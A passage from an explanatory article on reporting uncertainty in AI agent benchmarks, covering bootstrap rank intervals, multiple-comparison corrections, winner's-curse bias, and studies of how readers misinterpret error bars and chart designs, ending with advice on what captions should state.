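| Hermes | 0.0067 | 0.0021 to 0.0113 | 33% |
| OpenCode | 0.0055 | 0.0016 to 0.0094 | 35% |

The runs with the two models took place a day apart, so a change at the hosting company could have contributed to the difference. An earlier experiment that ran both models on the same day found a similar gain of 0.0075, though with only eight or nine runs of each.

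The upgrade may not be worthwhile even though the gain is statistically certain. It raised the list-price cost of a run about fifteenfold, and the gain fell to 0.0027 on flights from the following year.

### Ranks as distributions

With many agents, readers mostly look at the order. A bootstrap can show how uncertain that order is. Each resample draws one set of tasks for all agents, computes each agent's score on those tasks, and ranks the agents. Thousands of resamples give each agent a distribution of ranks. A grid can display these distributions, with a row for each agent, a column for each rank, and darker cells for more frequent ranks.

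Zhou did this for 16 models on programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 86.7%, ahead of o4-mini with 86.1%, but it came first in only 57% of the resamples. Zhou could separate three of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), a report on a competition to detect errors in descriptions of images, gives a stability figure for each neighbouring pair in its leaderboard. Near the top, these figures are mostly 0.35 to 0.47, close to a coin toss.

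The share of resamples in which an agent comes first is not the probability that it is the best. *What Comes Next?* (2026), which ranks 32 systems for continuing stories, makes this point about its top system, which came first in 88% of resamples. Resamples are drawn from the observed results, so an agent that did well by luck tends to do well in the resamples too. Agent F, for example, is ahead of agent E in 90% of resamples of the five tasks, but five tasks are too few to justify 90% confidence that F is better.

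If two agents are equally good, one of them will usually have a small lead by chance, and it will tend to keep that lead in ordinary bootstrap resamples. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) therefore draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, such as 268 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for each resample. This makes the noise in each resample larger relative to chance leads, but it also makes small real leads harder to see.

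They applied this method to 173 leaderboard entries. Two agents tied for first place with 79.2%, and they took 30.5% and 29.0% of the first places in the resamples. The third agent, with 78.8%, took 26.4%. Each leader's 80% rank interval ran from 1 to 6. The method groups agents whose rank intervals share at least one rank. The leading group contained 13 agents with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals.

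*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds rank intervals from paired tests instead. An agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of significantly better agents, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number of significantly worse ones. Among ten agents, one with two significantly better competitors and five significantly worse ones ranks between third and fifth.

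The choice of what to treat as a sample also affects how clearly agents can be told apart. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini could clearly separate 15 models when they counted every combination of question and prompt as an independent observation, but when they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, several rank intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth.

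### Many comparisons and lucky winners

Comparing each pair of eleven agents takes 55 tests. If all eleven were equally good, testing at the 5% level would still show a significant difference for about three pairs on average. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports twelve paired bootstrap intervals for ways of improving an agent's answers through repeated sampling or checking, and labels them as uncorrected for multiple comparisons. One of the twelve excludes zero, with a gain of 6.7 points and an interval of 1.7 to 13.3. If there were no real differences, twelve independent comparisons would still produce at least one interval that excludes zero 46% of the time.

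That interval is also weaker evidence than it looks. The published numbers are consistent with the new method gaining four passes and losing none across 60 tasks. If so, no bootstrap resample could contain a loss. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.125 for those counts.

Holm's correction limits the chance of making any false claim. For $m$ comparisons, the analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false claims among all claims made. With this correction, *UserSWE* could separate 17 of its 55 pairs by a score that gives more credit for faster solutions, but only 5 by whether the agent solved the task.

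The simplest remedy in a plot is to widen the intervals. They must be about 1.7 times as wide to cover all 55 differences at once with 95% confidence. Comparing every other agent with one baseline chosen in advance requires only ten comparisons, so the intervals can be narrower.

A correction for multiple comparisons accounts only for the comparisons included in it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed that the larger model helped pi more than the other scaffolds. After Holm's correction for the three pairs of scaffolds, pi's advantage over both Hermes (p = 0.015) and OpenCode (p = 0.003) was significant. They still call the finding exploratory because they chose to look at these pairs after seeing the data. On flights from the following year, pi's advantage over OpenCode was only 1.3 standard errors.

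Luck also inflates the score of the agent that comes first. To estimate the inflation, Xu and colleagues compared the winning score in each resample with the same agent's score on the full benchmark, then rescaled the average excess to the benchmark's real size. They estimated that the two SWE-bench leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

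They checked the method by choosing the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average discrepancy was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. A team can get an unbiased score for its chosen agent by testing it again on new tasks. Rerunning the old tasks would remove only the bias from luck in individual runs.

### Intervals or a decision rule

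Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals and effect sizes instead of significance tests. A threshold such as p < 0.05 labels each result significant or non-significant, and readers often take a non-significant result as proof of no difference. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes significant.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, illustrates the first problem. It compared its top two models on 251 pairs of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 35 that Claude Opus failed, and Opus passed 36 that Gemini failed, which gives p = 1.00. The paper calls the models tied, but the interval for the difference runs from −7.2 to +5.5 points, so either model could be several points better.

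Neuhof and Benjamini keep the tests but add an indifference margin, the largest gap that makes no practical difference, to deal with trivial differences. They test whether one agent is better by more than the margin, which is 2 points in one example, rather than whether it is better at all. They recommend setting the margin in advance from knowledge of the application, or choosing it on separate data.

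The two sides disagree more about how to use the calculation than about the calculation itself. A 95% interval that excludes zero generally corresponds to a significant test at the 5% level. Readers of a published figure have different needs, and an interval lets each of them apply a different margin. A team choosing an agent needs a rule, and setting it beforehand prevents the team from adjusting the standard to suit a favourite.

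Under such a rule, a team might switch agents only if the whole 95% interval for the improvement is above 3 points. The paired interval for the agents at 50% and 56% is 2 to 10 points, so the team would keep its current agent for now, even though the difference is statistically significant. The rule should also specify the tasks, the number of runs and the reasons for excluding a run, because a team that keeps adding runs until the interval is above the margin will too often get that result by chance.

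## What readers infer from error bars and distributions

An interval for the difference saves readers from comparing two error bars by eye, which even researchers do badly. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues showed published researchers in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine two means with error bars online, and asked them to adjust the figure until the difference was just significant at the 5% level. The 473 responses suggested that many had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance, and did not properly distinguish confidence intervals from standard errors.

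Readers need to interpret 95% confidence intervals and standard error bars differently. Suppose two means are independent and equally precise. When the difference between them is just significant, their 95% intervals overlap, but bars that show one standard error each way have a gap between them. When two bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.006 for 95% intervals and 0.16 for standard error bars.

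Many people also misunderstand what a single confidence interval means. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which Hoekstra and colleagues gave 562 Dutch students and researchers an interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, followed by six false statements about it. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, object that this result may be an artifact of the survey's design. They argue that confidence intervals have two interpretations, so accepting some of the six statements doesn't prove a misunderstanding. For someone choosing an agent, this dispute matters less than the more basic mistake of reading an interval for the mean as the range of individual results.

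### Bars and the values inside them

Drawing the mean as a solid bar can also mislead readers. In 2012 Newman and Scholl found that people think a value just below the top of the bar is more likely to belong to the data than a value equally far above it. For an agent that averages 55%, this "within-the-bar bias" would make a benchmark run of 45% seem more likely than one of 65%. The bias affected decisions as well as estimates in a task where participants played the head of a tyre manufacturer. Another mistake is to treat the top of the bar as the highest value in the data, as if the chart showed a count. In *Perception of means in bar charts*, Reimann found the within-the-bar bias without this mistake, which suggests that explaining that the bar shows an average would not be enough to remove the bias.

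*Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) tested the same bias for estimates with a margin of error, such as election polls. Each of the 240 participants judged 36 charts. They came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

In the first experiment, 96 people saw an estimate and a red dot that marked a possible outcome, and rated how likely that outcome was. With bar charts, they rated dots inside the bar as more likely than dots above it that were equally far from the mean. The difference disappeared with three designs that look the same above and below the mean: box plots, violin plots and gradient plots, which fade out towards less plausible values.

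A second experiment, with 48 people, moved information from the chart into text. The bias remained when only the possible outcome was in words. It disappeared when the margin of error was in words too. But participants then judged the direction of the outcome as expected in only 62% of trials, compared with 92% when the chart had error bars. Their confidence nevertheless rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

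In the third experiment, another 96 people compared two estimates. Those who saw bar charts predicted more one-sided results and were more confident, even when the difference was not statistically significant. These effects were small. Average confidence was 5.21 for bar charts and 5.02 to 5.07 for the other designs. Correll and Gleicher say the practical importance is hard to determine.

Bars with error bars also hide the shape of the data. Weissgerber and colleagues made this argument to biologists in 2015, pointing out that many different data sets can produce the same bar chart. Here are two agents with five runs each:

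- 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90
- 0.00, 0.05, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70

Both agents have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so their bars, standard errors and $t$ intervals are identical. For a user who needs a score of at least 0.40, the first agent succeeded in one of its five runs and the second in three of its five.

### The sliding boulder experiments

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested what people infer about individual results from different error bars. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win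 only 57% of the time.

Every participant saw a chart based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. For some, the error bars were 95% confidence intervals for the means, which extended about one metre each way. For the others they were 95% prediction intervals, which extended about 30 metres. Participants then stated the most they would pay for the special boulder and estimated its chance of winning. These are the averages when the caption described only what the chart showed:

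| | Payment offered | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Saw confidence intervals | 80 | 86% |
| Saw prediction intervals | 50 | 67% |
| Correct answer | 17.5 | 57% |

The correct payment for someone indifferent to risk is $17.50, the average value of raising the chance of winning a $250 prize by 7 percentage points. The analysis covered 1,743 people who had passed an attention check.

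Other participants saw the same charts with a caption that described both kinds of interval. For them, the gap in payments was 18 dollars instead of 30, and the standardized gap in the estimated chance of winning was 0.40 instead of 1.29. A good caption therefore helps a lot, but the chart still influenced people who had the full information.

A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added two designs. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the range of individual slides. The other was a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation in which each frame shows one random slide of each boulder. For the same small difference, people offered $88 with ordinary confidence intervals, $70 with the stretched axis, $52 with prediction intervals and $49 with the animation.

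Participants also distributed 100 balls across the distances they expected. Those who had seen either version of the confidence intervals produced distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, well below the true 15.3. With the other two designs, it was about 17.5 metres. Stretching the axis changed how much participants would pay but barely corrected their estimates of the spread.

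These participants were members of the public. Zhang and colleagues then ran three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty, who saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the mean, the spread of outcomes, or both. Even these experts significantly overestimated effects when they saw only the uncertainty of the mean. Showing both made their judgements more accurate and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the results.

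### What each display answers

The comparison of GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.3 Flash in the flight-delay experiment closely resembles the boulder contest. The larger model's mean score was 0.0091 higher, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.0104, and each model had about 150 runs.

On a chart of 95% confidence intervals, the bars would extend about 0.0017 either way and be far apart. Readers could easily conclude that almost any run of the larger model beats almost any run of the smaller one, even though the larger model lost 28% of single-run comparisons. On a chart of prediction intervals, the bars would extend about 0.020 either way and overlap for more than three quarters of their length. Readers could then conclude that the models perform equally well, even though the gain is more than seven times its standard error.

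Both charts would be correct. The first shows which model is better on average, which matters to someone who will run a model thousands of times. Someone who will run it once and use the result would care more about the second, which shows what the next run is likely to score.

The evidence is much stronger for the first mistake than for the second. Hofman and colleagues asked only about individual outcomes, a task that favours charts of individual outcomes, and left it to future studies to test how such charts affect beliefs about the mean. They warn that a chart showing only standard deviations makes it harder to judge whether a difference between means is systematic.

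Marking the mean on a chart of outcomes may slightly bias how readers judge the results. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested four ways of showing a distribution, each with and without the mean. Adding the mean biased people's estimates of effect size and their decisions, perhaps because some of them judged the effect by the distance between the two means and ignored the spread. The bias was small, though, and without the mean, it would be hard to see which agent does better on average.

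### Unlabelled error bars

Readers can't tell what error bars represent if they have no label. Correll and Gleicher examined 163 papers from a leading visualization conference between 2010 and 2013. Of the 46 that displayed means, 36 used error bars, and 22 of those left them unlabelled. The labelled ones included ranges, standard errors, standard deviations and confidence intervals at two levels. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars were standard errors, 42% were standard deviations and only one was a 95% confidence interval.

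In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo looked at AI developers' charts from around the release of GPT-5.5 and found that error bars were becoming more common but nearly always showed standard errors. Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system. Scale AI labelled the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range", and Epoch AI labelled its standard errors in just two views of an interactive chart. METR was the only organization Arawjo came across that drew 95% intervals, and these were almost invisibly faint.

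Anthropic's label read "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". As Arawjo points out, readers can't tell from this whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, or, if they are confidence intervals, at what level. The label does include the resampling unit, which most labels omit, so readers know the bars were computed with the set of problems held fixed.

The missing information can change the interval a lot. Suppose a report gives a score of "50% ± 3" from four benchmark runs on a fixed set of tasks. Using the $t$ multiplier for four runs, readers should infer one of these 95% intervals for the mean:

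| What the 3 points are | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|
| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 47.0% to 53.0% |
| Standard deviation between benchmark runs | 45.2% to 54.8% |
| Standard error of the mean | 40.5% to 59.5% |

In large samples, a bar of one standard error each way is about half as wide as the 95% interval. With four runs, it is less than a third as wide, so following the usual advice to double the bar gives an interval that is too narrow.

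### Objections to distribution plots

Distribution plots have drawbacks. Hofman and colleagues considered printing every result twice, once with each kind of error bar, but thought doubling the number of plots in all papers would be excessive. Putting both kinds of error bar on one axis saves space but makes small differences between means harder to see. In the flight-delay experiment, an axis that covers two standard deviations around every agent's mean must span about 0.052, and all six means fall within less than a fifth of that range.

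The layout of the flight-delay chart is a practical compromise. Each agent's row shows the individual runs and the confidence interval for the mean, and it needs hardly more height than an error bar alone. A second panel with its own axis can show the differences that matter. This layout works for six agents and perhaps for twenty, but not for a leaderboard with 173 entries. A table of means and intervals is more useful there, with distributions only for the agents that readers are likely to choose between.

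There is less evidence that non-specialists will misread unfamiliar plots. Correll and Gleicher's participants, who had no particular training, did slightly better with violin and gradient plots than with familiar bar charts. In *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error*, clinicians saw patients' test scores with several displays of uncertainty, and most interpreted them accurately. But individuals differed widely, and some made decisions that lengthened fictional patients' expected wait by more than a month.

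These results may not carry over fully to agents. The boulder slides followed a bell curve, and the estimates Correll and Gleicher used roughly did too. Agent scores often cluster at zero or have two separate peaks, and readers may find those shapes harder to interpret. Individual dots are the safest way to show them because readers don't need to understand a smoothing method.

### Gradient plots, quantile dot plots and tables

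A gradient plot shows the most plausible values in solid colour and fades out beyond them, so readers don't see a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. Correll and Gleicher based the fading on the $t$ distribution, which suits means of bell-shaped data. Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that works with any interval method. In this version, the 95% interval is solid, and the colour fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval.

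For an agent that passed all eight runs of a task, the Wilson method gives a solid block from 68% to 100%. Below that, the colour fades to 20% opacity at a pass rate of 55% and to 2% at 42%. Readers can see at a glance that eight passes are compatible with a rather unreliable agent. The percentile bootstrap would give no fading.

Gradient plots can replace error bars, but not a plot of the distribution of runs. The violin plots in Correll and Gleicher's experiments also showed the uncertainty of a mean, whereas most software uses violin plots to show the individual results. Their findings therefore support a better way to draw an interval, and a reader who mistakes one kind of violin plot for the other will misjudge the spread.

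Quantile dot plots show a distribution as a small number of equally likely outcomes, often 20, stacked as dots that readers can count. If 20 dots represent the bootstrap distribution of the difference between agents F and E, two of them fall at or below zero, because F was ahead in 90% of resamples. People often judge probabilities better as counts than as percentages, and Hofman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such displays improved decisions, including decisions about when to catch a bus. With fewer than 20 runs, it is better to plot the actual results, because 20 quantiles would suggest more data than exist. Quantile dots also look exactly like dots for individual runs, so the plot needs a label to identify which it shows. Animated outcomes performed about as well as prediction intervals in the boulder experiment, but they only work on a screen.

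A table with an interval is compact and gives exact numbers that other researchers can reuse, but numbers alone may not improve understanding. *Not a panacea* added means, standard deviations and effect sizes to research summaries for medical students and found no systematic reduction in misconceptions. The main exception was a large study with a small effect, where stating the effect size helped. Benchmark results with many runs and small gains resemble that case, so including an effect size in the table may help. A column with the 10th and 90th percentiles of individual runs would also show their spread, which a mean and its interval do not show.

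### What the caption must state

The first thing a caption must state is what each mark represents, including the confidence level of any interval. It also needs these five items:

| Item | Why readers need it | Five-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | For performance on similar tasks, 20 results from 5 tasks are much weaker evidence than 20 results from 20 tasks | 5 |
| Runs per task | With three runs per task, percentile intervals for fixed tasks are about 18% too narrow | 4 |
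| Resampling unit | The standard error is 6.6 points when resampling runs and 17.9 when resampling tasks | Runs, with the tasks fixed |
| Interval method | Eight passes in eight runs give 100% to 100% with the bootstrap and 68% to 100% with the Wilson method | Percentile bootstrap, 10,000 resamples |
| Excluded runs and reasons | In the flight-delay experiment, the seven highest scores came from runs that broke the data rules | None |

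For a chart of the five-task example, the whole caption could read: "Dots show the scores of four benchmark runs on five tasks. The bar is a 95% confidence interval for the mean on these tasks, not a prediction for a single run. We computed it with a percentile bootstrap, resampling the runs within each task 10,000 times, and did not correct for the small number of runs. We excluded no runs."
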